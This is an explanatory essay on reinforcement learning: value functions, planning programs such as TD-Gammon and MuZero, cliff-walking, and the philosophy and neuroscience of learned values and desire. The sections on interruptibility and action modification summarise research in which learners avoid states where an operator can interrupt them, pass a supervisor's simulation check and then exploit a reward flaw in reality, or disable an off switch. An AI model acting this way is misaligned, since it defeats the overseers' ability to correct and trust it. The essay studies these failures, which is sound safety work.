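Some errors in the critic matter much more than others. If it values the fork at 2 instead of 3.5, both turns give positive TD errors, 2 for left and 1 for right, and the rat reinforces whichever one it takes. But left gets the bigger boost. Averaged over the two equally likely turns, the preference for left still rises by 0.25, so the mistake only adds noise. If the critic instead overrates the right branch at 5, right turns look better than left turns, and the actor learns to go the wrong way.

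If training continues, the rat will find that the right branch leads to at most 3, the critic's estimate will fall, and the actor will gradually reverse its preference. If training stops first, the actor will keep the preference for right that it learned from the critic's error, even if someone then corrects or discards the critic.

The actor's preferences also differ from values. Left is worth 1 more than right, but as long as the rat sometimes goes right, training keeps widening the gap between the two preferences, with no upper limit. A large gap can therefore result from long training on a small advantage. In an unfamiliar situation, the critic's values might also favour a different goal from the one the actor's preferences favour.

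### Scoring where a plan ends

An agent with a world-model can try out actions in imagination, but it can rarely follow them to the end. It can stop after $k$ steps and let a learned value stand in for everything beyond:

$$\text{score} = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1}\hat r_k + \gamma^k V(\hat s_k)$$

The hats mark the model's predictions. The expression has the same form as the $n$-step return, except that the agent predicts the rewards before choosing an action instead of collecting them.

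Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent compares two plans of two steps each. The first plan gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and ends in a state with a learned value of 2, so its score is $1 + 0.81 \times 2 = 2.62$. The second gives no reward but ends in a state with a learned value of 5, so its score is $0.81 \times 5 = 4.05$ and the agent chooses it. If someone lowered that value to 3, the second plan's score would be 2.43 and the agent would choose the first plan instead. In a game that gives a reward only for winning, the score of any plan that stops before the game ends comes entirely from the learned value.

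TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, used this method. Its world-model was the rules of the game. Its neural network took in a position and estimated the probability of each kind of win for each side. The first versions considered every legal move and chose the one that led to the best-rated position. Version 2 also considered the opponent's replies to the most promising moves, weighted by the probabilities of the 21 different dice rolls.

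The network learned by playing against itself and applying TD(λ). Without hand-designed features, it played at the level of an intermediate human, about as well as an earlier Tesauro program that had learned from an expert's evaluations. Version 2.1, which added expert features and trained for 1.5 million games, lost to the expert Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

TD-Gammon's values also led it to moves that experts had rejected. With certain opening rolls, most players made a risky move called slotting, which exposes a piece for the sake of a stronger position later. TD-Gammon's values favored splitting its two rearmost pieces instead. Tournament players tried this, found that it worked, and within a few years had largely given up slotting.

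AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, uses a more selective search. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. Each simulation follows moves that have scored well so far or that a policy network recommends, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The value network scores that position, and the score updates the average of every move on the way there. After many simulations, AlphaZero plays the move that its search favoured most. (AlphaZero trains its value network on the final results of games, so its values come from Monte Carlo learning and not from TD, but they play the same part in choosing moves.)

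MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches in much the same way but has to learn the model it searches with. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), one learned function turns the agent's observations into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state, and a third predicts a policy and a value. MuZero uses this learned value to score positions, whereas older tree-search methods often played random moves from a position to see who won.

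*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, tested it against AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move for each player. MuZero did slightly better at Go, even though it used less computation per position. More planning helped much less in Atari, with performance levelling off at around 100 simulations. The paper suggests that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari. If so, extra search would produce more plans without scoring them more reliably.

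Both programs also train their policy network to imitate the results of the search. The learned values therefore affect behaviour both by scoring plans during play and by shaping the policy network, which determines which plans the search considers. Deleting the value network would end the scoring, but the policy network would retain what it had already learned.

### The cliff

An agent's update rule can change what it tends to do even when the rewards stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are undiscounted, and the agent chooses actions ε-greedily with ε = 0.1.

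The shortest safe route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, which takes 13 steps. Q-learning learns this route. Sarsa learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid. (A route along the top row would take 17 steps.)

The square on the cliff's edge that is 8 steps from the goal shows why. If the agent makes no mistakes after its next move, moving right is worth −8. Moving up or left is worth −10, because it leaves the agent 9 steps from the goal. Moving down is worth $-100 - 13 = -113$. Q-learning uses the best of these values, so it rates the square at −8.

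An ε-greedy agent moves right with probability 0.925 and in each of the other directions with probability 0.025. If we plug in the same four values, Sarsa's target uses this average for the square:

$$0.925 \times (-8) + 0.05 \times (-10) + 0.025 \times (-113) \approx -10.7$$

The square directly above is 9 steps from the goal, but a single slip from there can't reach the cliff, so the same calculation gives it a value of about −9.1. Q-learning therefore values the edge square more highly (−8 against −9), while Sarsa values the square above it more highly (−9.1 against −10.7). As Sarsa continues learning, its values also include the risk of several slips in a row, which can move its route further from the edge.

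Q-learning's short route along the edge would be the best one for an agent that never explored, but this agent explores throughout training. It has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling at the start and at each of the ten squares along the edge, so about a quarter of its attempts end in the cliff. Q-learning therefore collects less reward than Sarsa during training, although its values are correct for the optimal policy. If both agents stopped exploring after training, the Q-learning agent would do better, because it would walk the short route without falling. If exploration faded gradually during training, both agents would end up on the short route.

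The results also depend on how long training lasts and on the step size. *Reinforcement Learning* includes 2009 experiments by van Seijen and colleagues in which Expected Sarsa collected more reward over the first 100 episodes than either of the other methods at every step size. They suggest that Q-learning first finds a detour away from the cliff and then refines it into a path along the edge. On this account, Q-learning collects less reward during training as its path gets closer to the theoretical best.

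Both agents were trained with the same punishment for falling, but the Sarsa agent acts more cautiously because its learned values take into account its own tendency to slip. Someone who watched the two trained agents might wrongly guess that the Sarsa agent's designers had punished falls more severely.

### Interrupting an agent while it learns

A human operator who overrides an agent changes its actions much as a random slip does. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked which agents would have their learning biased by such interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot an unintended reason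 to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong note that leaving the interrupted episodes out of the training data is also likely to introduce a bias.

Their solution begins by treating an interruption as the operator temporarily replacing the agent's policy, rather than as something the world does to the agent. The learner records the forced action as if the agent had chosen it. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns in the long run to act as well as if no one would ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents and requires that the policy an agent eventually learns have the same expected value whether or not anyone interrupted its training.

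Q-learning meets the condition. It learns accurate information about what an action leads to even when the operator forces that action. Its target uses the best available next action, so it doesn't matter that the operator might force a different one. Sarsa fails because its target uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if the operator forced it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a small example. An agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ can take action $b$ for a reward of 0.9 and stay where it is, or action $a$ for a reward of 1, which takes it to a second state. There, $a$ earns another 1, but an operator may force the agent to take $b$ for no reward. Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ and always choosing $b$ is worth 1.8. If at least half the interruptions succeed, choosing $a$ is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to choose $b$ and never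 enters the state where the operator can interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When computing the target, the learner draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the operator forced. They call this version Safe Sarsa.

The proofs make strong assumptions. The environment must have finitely many states, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, the rewards must be bounded, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, which constant interruptions could prevent. Some interruptions therefore have to fail during learning, although the failure rate can shrink towards zero. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that an interruption fails in a state is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits, which is 1 per cent after 10,000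 visits. The guarantee applies only in the limit and does not bound the bias at any earlier time.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, and look only at the bias that interruptions add. Their result means that being interrupted doesn't teach a learner to avoid or seek interruptions, but it doesn't give the learner a reason to help the operator either. An agent interrupted at the same time every night, for instance, should prepare for it, but a safely interruptible agent acts as if it will never be interrupted again. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem, along with whether all methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe so easily.

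### When the executed action is not the chosen one

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to anything that can change an agent's action before it is executed, such as a safety filter, a damaged motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy. In their model, the agent chooses an action using its policy $\pi$, but the executed action follows a distribution $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where the executed action is always the one the agent chose.

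When nothing modifies an agent's actions, maximising total reward and solving the Bellman equations lead to the same optimal behaviour. Langlois and Everitt prove that modifications break this equivalence. Q-learning converges to the values that would be optimal if no actions were modified. So does Virtual Sarsa, their generalisation of Safe Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action actually executed, so its values account for future modifications. But it still picks its current action as if that action won't be modified, because $Q(s,a)$ is the return when the agent actually carries out $a$. Methods such as evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, aim for the policy that does best with all the modifications in place.

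They tested the four methods in a game where an agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3. In 10 per cent of cases, the game sends the agent to the setting it did not choose, to guarantee exploration. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

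| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs of each method gave these results. An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8.

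The Q-learning agent never stops choosing to exploit, even though the supervisor almost always makes it abort and it loses 3. It makes this choice because its table correctly records a reward of −3 for aborting and 3 for actually exploiting. These values don't account for the supervisor, so they stay far above the returns the agent gets.

Evolution strategies earned the most reward by finding a policy that behaves well in simulation, passes the check and then exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because their open attempts to exploit the flaw show the supervisor that the reward is wrong. They also cite earlier work in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions.

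Earlier experiments by Leike and colleagues (2017) suggested that off-policy learners ignore modifications and on-policy learners adapt to them. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but ignores them. Whether a learner adapts depends on which next action it uses to compute its target.

Ignoring modifications has a drawback, which Langlois and Everitt show with two small grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then become random and it struggles to reach its goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each method treated the two kinds of modification alike, although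 the designers wanted the agent to ignore the off switch and avoid the whisky.

The convergence proofs cover values stored in tables and require the agent to keep experiencing every action in every state. ε-greedy exploration may not achieve this if a supervisor can block actions. In some environments, Empirical Sarsa also has nothing to converge to, because no policy is greedy with respect to its own values. In one such environment, a modification happens only if the policy chooses a particular action with certainty.

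A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both grid worlds by changing what the learner records. If the learner records the action the agent chose instead of the one it carried out, the whisky's effects become part of how the world responds to that choice. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky, and it would still ignore the off switch if the learner kept recording the forced actions in that world. This works only if the changes to the agent's actions depend solely on the state and what the policy would do in it. That condition fails when a supervisor checks the agent's behaviour in simulation before letting it act in reality.

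## In what sense do learned values motivate an agent?

### Working through steps that bring nothing

In the three-room corridor, the only reward was a 1 for leaving room C. Suppose room A now also contains a snack that gives a reward of 0.75 and ends the episode. An agent that knows about the snack but has never walked the corridor gives the walk a value of 0, so it eats the snack. After training with $\gamma = 0.9$, it values continuing from A at 0.81, so it walks past the snack even though it gets no reward until it leaves room C.

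In room B the agent compares its options afresh. Going on is worth 0.9 and turning back is worth 0.73, so it keeps going without needing a stored decision to do so. If someone reset the value of B to 0, the agent would stop at the snack, although the corridor and its rewards would be the same as before. The learned values motivate the walk in the sense that changing them alone changes what the agent chooses. The choice also depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the correct value of going on from A is only 0.64, so even a fully trained agent eats the snack.

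Once the values are accurate, every TD error along the corridor is zero, but the agent still walks. It learned the route from positive TD errors, and it keeps moving because its options differ in value.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, argues that value on its own produces too much persistence. If a maze didn't end at the goal, an agent that maximised value would stay there and collect the reward forever. He proposes that agents choose goals by expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the TD errors they can expect on the way. With the estimates held fixed, that sum equals the true value minus the estimated value:

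$$U(s) = V(s) - \hat V(s)$$

For room A in the original corridor, this is 0.81 before the first walk and 0.044 after ten walks, and it approaches 0 with further walks. A goal motivates the agent less as the agent masters it. An agent that followed only this rule would also stop pursuing rewards it knew how to get, so Gershman suggests combining the rule with ordinary value.

His evidence includes a gambling experiment in which people's momentary well-being tracked their recent prediction errors, but this result is about how people felt, not which goals they chose. He also grants that an ordinary value function can reproduce any such behaviour if the state includes enough about the agent. For example, if the state includes hunger, food loses value after a meal.

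### Keys, tools and money

Julia Haas, a philosopher at DeepMind, gives an example of a valued means in *Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for philosophers. Grinding coffee beans almost certainly isn't rewarding, but it acquires a high expected value because it is a necessary step to drinking coffee, which may be rewarding.

A key works the same way. Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ is one step from a locked door, and opening the door brings a reward of 1. With the key in hand, its position is worth 0.9. With the key on the floor beside it, the position is worth 0.81, because picking up the key takes a step. If the key is gone for good, the position is worth 0. So holding the key adds 0.09 when the agent could easily pick it up again and 0.9 when it couldn't replace it. The key has no value to an agent whose policy never opens the door.

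An object that can be used to get many different rewards gains value from all of them, and money is the extreme case. Suppose an agent will be either hungry or thirsty when it reaches a shop, with equal probability. Food brings a reward of 4 if the agent is hungry and 1 if it is thirsty, while drink brings 1 if it is hungry and 4 if it is thirsty. Ignoring discounting, a voucher for food is worth 2.5 on average, and so is a voucher for drink. A coin that buys either one is never itself a reward, but it is worth 4 because the agent can wait to see which it needs.

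A stored action value doesn't show whether the action is an end or a means. Picking up the key has a value of 0.81, and so would eating a sweet that gave a reward of 0.81 and ended the episode. Philosophers distinguish intrinsic desires, for things wanted for their own sake, from instrumental desires, for things wanted as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) traces instrumental desires to reasoning, conscious or not, that one thing would make another more likely. A model-free agent does no such reasoning when it reaches for the key. The key became attractive because it led to the reward, but the attraction doesn't depend on a belief that it does.

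Because all these values are on one scale, an agent can compare options that have nothing else in common, such as a key, a snack and a rest. Many neuroeconomists think human brains do something similar. According to Haas, they usually ask people to choose between offers, work out from the choices how much each offer is worth to each person, and look for brain signals that match those values. People value a larger payment less when it comes with a more demanding task, so researchers can measure mental effort by how much it lowers the payment's value.

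Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, prefers the term "common scale" to "common currency" because largely separate brain networks process good and bad. People can still trade one off against the other. In a standard reinforcement-learning agent, gains and losses add up to a single number.

### Going upstairs for a sweater

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would work like the brain, bases his account of human motivation on a method related to TD learning. In his main example, he is downstairs and cold, and thinks of putting on a cosy sweater. Fetching it from upstairs takes thirty seconds, and he gets no warmer on the way, so something must keep him going until he reaches it.

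In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes proposes that a single brain signal, which he calls valence, determines what happens to each thought. If the valence is positive, the thought stays active and the movements it involves tend to go ahead. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and finds another, partly at random. So to explain the climb, he has to explain what keeps the valence positive for thirty seconds.

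On his account, a learned predictor takes the current thought as input and estimates its valence. Innate circuitry in the brainstem and hypothalamus then sets the actual valence. This circuitry receives direct evidence about only a limited range of things, such as warmth, pain and the taste of food. While he is on the stairs, it has no evidence about the sweater, so it uses the estimate unchanged, and a positive estimate keeps him climbing. Once he has the sweater on, the circuitry receives evidence of warmth and replaces the estimate with its own value.

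The predictor learns to match the actual valence a fraction of a second later, say 0.3 seconds. If $\hat v$ is the guess and $R$ is the value set by an override, the target for each guess is

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if the circuitry overrides} \\ \hat v(\text{next thought}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line bootstraps, as TD(0) does with no reward and no discount. While the thought stays the same, the guess is its own target and the error is zero, so even a bad guess can persist until an override arrives. Byrnes illustrates this with the therapist David Burns's memory of overcoming a fear of heights at school. Burns stood terrified at the top of a ladder for about fifteen minutes, until the fear suddenly vanished and didn't come back. Byrnes thinks innate circuitry eventually overrode the fear and the predictor learned from the correction. The story fits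 his model, but it also fits other explanations of why fear fades when nothing bad happens.

Thirty seconds is 100 steps of 0.3 seconds, so TD(0) with a table would be as slow here as in a corridor of 100 rooms. In Byrnes's solution, the idea "I'm getting my sweater" is active throughout the climb and is part of the predictor's input. Suppose the predictor adds up the weights of the ideas present, like the learner in the blocking example. If the override is 1 and the step size is 0.5, the first trip raises this idea's weight to 0.5. On the second trip, the guess is 0.5 from the bottom stair onwards.

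The same shortcut creates a problem, because he can't judge whether he is getting closer from an idea that is active all the way up. He could also enjoy the idea without acting on it. Byrnes answers that the brain can distinguish a fantasy from a workable plan, and that the predictor learns early in life that workable plans are more likely to come just before the actual experience. Valence then rises as a plan becomes more definite. Byrnes doesn't claim to know which brain signals mark the difference, so much of his explanation depends on a world-model whose workings he doesn't specify.

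Byrnes's predictor also differs from a textbook value function in that it estimates the next override rather than the sum of all future rewards. Suppose one plan leads to two pleasures of 3, one after the other, and a second plan leads to a single pleasure of 4. Without discounting, a textbook value function gives the first plan the higher value, 6 to 4, while Byrnes's predictor gives the second the higher value, 4 to 3. The two methods agree when there is only one reward, at the end, as in a game of Go.

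He prefers the next override because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem to him twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. This is introspection, and he accepts that a sum could give the same result if the rewards depended on the values. He guesses that the brain does something in between, but closer to his version.

Byrnes argues that such a predictor need not ignore what comes after the next override. He imagines a jelly bean that tastes good but will cause a monster to bite off his arm tomorrow. He says he wouldn't eat it, because he would be thinking about tomorrow, and that would make the whole plan seem bad. Foresight then depends on what comes to mind. A textbook value function, by contrast, could steer an agent away from a delayed harm even if the agent couldn't think about the future, as long as it had suffered the harm often enough.

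Valence also belongs to thoughts, whereas textbook values belong to states and actions. Going to the gym can be attractive when thought of as keeping a New Year's resolution and unattractive when thought of as spending an hour in a loud, cold, smelly room. Valence is different from pleasure, too. Climbing the stairs to get a sweater may be unpleasant, but it has positive valence because the person is thinking about the sweater.

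*[Valence series] 1. Introduction* describes the claim that people do things exactly when the valence is positive as almost a tautology. If so, the fact that someone climbs the stairs is no evidence for the theory. The claims that could turn out to be false are that one signal has all these effects and that the brain learns to predict it in this way. Byrnes has worked through the circuit in his head but hasn't simulated it, and he says he has no conclusive proof. (Recordings of dopamine neurons bear on parts of it.)

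### Sutskever on emotions

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared human emotions to a value function in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions hardcoded by evolution modulate the human value function, and that people may need this modulation to be effective.

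Sutskever didn't name the patient or the source and wasn't sure whether the cause was a stroke or an accident, so his story is an illustration, not clinical evidence. Even if the story is accurate, it is hard to say what the man had lost. Carruthers lists four parts of a typical emotion: an appraisal of the situation, bodily arousal, an urge towards particular movements, and valence. Losing all emotion could affect all four, but only valence looks much like a learned value.

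The man's two problems may also have had different causes. If the damage had made all his options seem equally good, that alone would not explain his hours of hesitation, because a softmax agent with equal values would pick socks at random and without delay. The explanation would also need something like a rule that he kept deliberating until one option stood out. His bad financial decisions could have come from wrong values as easily as from missing ones.

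Sutskever also told Patel that value functions don't play a very prominent role in current AI. He said developers usually train reasoning models by grading the finished solution and using the score to train every step that led to it. With a value function, a model that found an approach unpromising after a thousand steps could learn from that immediately and become less likely to choose the approach next time. He added that one can do the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

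This value function has a different role from the emotions in his story. It speeds up training, and the finished model could act without it, whereas the man with brain damage seems to have lost something he needed when making decisions.

### Are learned values desires?

An agent that takes its highest-valued option looks a lot like a person doing what they most want. Whether its values are desires depends on what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that wanting something means being disposed to act to bring it about. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) discusses a well-known counterexample by Warren Quinn, in which a man turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but it seems wrong to say that he wants them to be on.

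Timothy Schroeder, later joined by Nomy Arpaly, defines desire by its connection to learning. In their reward theory, to want something for its own sake is to be organised so that representing it as happening triggers reward learning. They reach this view by asking what in the brain causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that people associate with desire, which they conclude is the reward system.

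A review of Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews shows that his argument equates reward as whatever reinforces behaviour with reward as getting something one desires. Someone who keeps these two senses apart can accept the science of reinforcement and still reject his theory of desire. The theory also implies that a creature unable to move or feel could want sunny days if it could represent them and learn in the right way. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, accepts this kind of result and argues that an actor-critic program could plausibly have desires.

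On the reward theory, an agent desires whatever counts as a reward for it, so even if the theory is right, it doesn't make learned values desires. It explains wanting coffee for its own sake but not wanting to grind the beans to make it. Haas therefore proposes that to desire something is to unconsciously assign it either reward or expected value, which covers means as well as ends. She adds that philosophers might eventually do better to replace the word "desire" with these two technical terms.

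Pober goes further and identifies desire with the reward system's expectation of reward. He imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs but tries them to be polite and loves them. He also imagines Homer, whose mouth waters at a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but who finds it far too sweet when he eats it. The original theory seems to imply that Marge had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer hadn't wanted the chocolate. Its defenders can reply that Marge wanted anything that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and that Marge began to want frog legs after trying them.

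Pober's main argument is that only the expectation of reward is active early enough to cause people to try to get things. They try before they have the thing, but the brain's response to received reward comes only once it has arrived. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that what they call desire is a lasting feature of how a person is organised, which exists before the person acts. Pober answers that such a state has to become active to cause anything, and that this one becomes active too late.

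A trained Q-learning agent fits Pober's point because it chooses actions using its stored values, and the reward function is only a more distant cause of those choices.

Arpaly and Schroeder considered this alternative and rejected it, because a prediction is true or false and a desire is neither. Philosophers often call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Learned values look like beliefs on this test, because if the rat expects 4 and gets 1, the TD update lowers its expectation. A thirsty person who finds no water, by contrast, hasn't made a mistake and remains thirsty.

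A prediction can motivate an agent because of how the agent uses it. Suppose a rat at a fork has stored values of 4 for left and 3 for right, and someone reverses its choice rule so that it picks the lower value instead of the higher one. The rat now goes right, even though the stored values are still accurate predictions of what each turn would bring if it chose well afterwards. A spectator could make the same predictions without wanting the rat to go either way. So the predictions alone don't amount to a desire, but together with a rule that favours higher values they do much of what a desire does.

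Carruthers defends a similar view of valence in people and animals. He argues that valence represents how good or bad something is. A rival theory holds that valence is a command meaning "more of this" or "less of this". On Carruthers's view, valence motivates by influencing decisions, which then lead to action. He doesn't think the link to action clearly favours either theory, and he allows that a single state might be both a description and a command.

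Learned values differ from desires in two further ways. David Lewis showed that standard decision theory becomes inconsistent if the strength of a desire equals the degree of belief that its object is good, although other philosophers have defended reformulated versions of that idea. Learned values estimate future reward rather than goodness, so his result doesn't apply directly to them. The strength of a desire also usually means how much it influences action. For learned values, that influence corresponds more closely to the differences in value between options than to the size of any one value.

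If learned values motivate an agent only when it uses them to choose actions, then whether they motivate depends on how the agent works. A Q-learning agent's values do, as do the values a planner uses to score its plans, but a critic's values don't once training is over. The actor's preferences are not predictions, so the objection about truth doesn't apply to them. But an actor without a critic has tendencies to act and nothing that rates the results, which makes it much like Quinn's man with the radios.

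## What do experiments on animals show about value and motivation?

Researchers can change a stored value in a program and see whether the program's choice changes. They can't yet edit an animal's values as directly, so they record neurons, interfere with them and watch what the animal does. Much of this work concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain cells release into brain areas involved in choice and movement.

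### Juice, a light and a missing reward

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) interprets recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice would have come.

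The TD error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, behaves in the same way. Suppose the juice is a reward of 1 and there is no discounting:

| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | δ | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

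In the second row, the burst comes entirely from a rise in learned value. No juice arrives with the light, but the monkey couldn't predict when the light would come on, so seeing it raises the monkey's expectation of juice.

The dip comes more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to trigger it, so the brain must keep track of the time since the light. Schultz and colleagues modeled this by treating each moment after the light as a separate cue with its own weight, though they admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain does it. Their model also doesn't easily explain why, when the juice came half a second early, the neurons fired a burst but showed no dip at the usual time. With a separate weight for each moment, the model would still predict juice then, so it should produce a dip unless the early juice somehow cancels the prediction.

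Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons. The neurons did not respond differently to a piece of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal learning only from such a general signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

### Teaching now or acting now

A prediction error could affect behaviour by changing the values that guide later choices, or by making the animal more likely to act straight away. Schultz and colleagues proposed both. They simulated a creature that looks around an arena containing coloured blocks, each colour worth a different reward. When its gaze moves from a poor spot to a better one, the rise in value is a positive error, and the creature can use that error to decide to walk that way without needing to learn anything at that moment.

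Recordings can't separate these roles or show that dopamine has either of them. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested the teaching role by creating an artificial prediction error where there should be none. They used blocking, in which a new cue gains no value because an older cue already predicts the reward.

The rats first learned, over 14 or 15 sessions, that they could get sugar water from a port while a certain sound was on. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the sugar water stayed the same. In two groups of rats, a laser could activate dopamine neurons through an implanted fibre. One of these groups received a one-second train of laser pulses with each delivery of sugar water, and the other received the pulses between trials. A third group received the pulses with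 the sugar water but lacked the gene that made the laser effective.

The rats then saw the light alone, without sugar or laser pulses. On the first trial, the group with the artificial error spent more time in the port than either of the other groups, so these rats had learned about the light, which blocking would normally have prevented. The effect was brief, and averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

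In a second experiment, rats that had learned to expect sugar after a sound got none, but a laser activated their dopamine neurons when the sugar should have come. They kept visiting the port more than the control rats did. They also visited it more the next day, when there was no stimulation, so an immediate burst of energy can't explain those later visits.

Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation had made the sugar seem better. They paired the stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. This makes it more likely that the artificial burst worked as an error signal.

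It is less certain what the dopamine burst taught the animals. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments that activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned which events follow which. The earlier cues did not gain value. Instead, the rats linked them to the particular events that came next, even when those events had no value. This is closer to building a model of the world than to caching a value.

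Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded natural dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*). The release tracked errors in these predictions as well as errors in predicting reward. An update rule like TD's can learn to predict quantities other than reward, so these results are compatible with TD-like learning. But they mean that a dopamine burst alone is not evidence that a cue has gained value.

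### How hard to work

Animals choose how fast to act as well as what to do, while the agents described so far choose only what to do. Drugs that act on dopamine strongly affect animals' speed and effort. Rats with little dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, an area that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine, tend to settle for food that is easier to get instead of working hard for other food.

Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, extended reinforcement learning to cover speed. Their simulated rat can press a lever, poke its nose into a food tray or do something else, such as groom. For each action, it also picks a time $\tau$ in which to complete it. Acting faster takes more effort, at a cost of $C/\tau$. Acting slowly delays everything else the rat could be doing. If it earns reward at an average rate of $\bar R$ per second, spending $\tau$ seconds on one action costs it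 $\bar R\tau$. Leaving aside costs that don't depend on speed, the total and the best time are

$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \bar R\,\tau, \qquad \tau^* = \sqrt{C/\bar R}$$

With $C = 4$ and an average reward of 1 per second, the rat should take 2 seconds. If the average rises to 4 per second, it should take 1 second.

A higher average reward explains why hungry rats do everything faster, even grooming or pressing a lever for water. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, which raises its average reward, so it gives up more reward with every second it spends on something else. The simulated rats also reproduced some well-known patterns, such as dividing their presses between two levers roughly in proportion to the rewards when the levers gave rewards at different rates.

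Niv and colleagues proposed that the background level of dopamine, rather than its brief bursts, represents the average reward rate, $\bar R$. If so, a drug that raised the background level would speed an animal up immediately, without new learning. Their simulations support the trade-off between effort and delay but can't show that dopamine represents $\bar R$.

A test with healthy people counts against that part of the proposal. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) used two tasks in which people decided how much effort to make. Changing dopamine affected their vigour, but the effect did not depend on the value of what they were giving up. Dopamine may therefore energise action for some other reason, such as making effort seem less burdensome.

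### Rats that approach the cue

A learned prediction and a learned attraction usually develop together. Flagel, Clark and colleagues separated them in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), using two lines of rats bred over about twenty generations for how much they explored an unfamiliar place. On each trial, a lit lever appeared for 8 seconds and then withdrew, and a food pellet dropped into a tray regardless of what the rat did.

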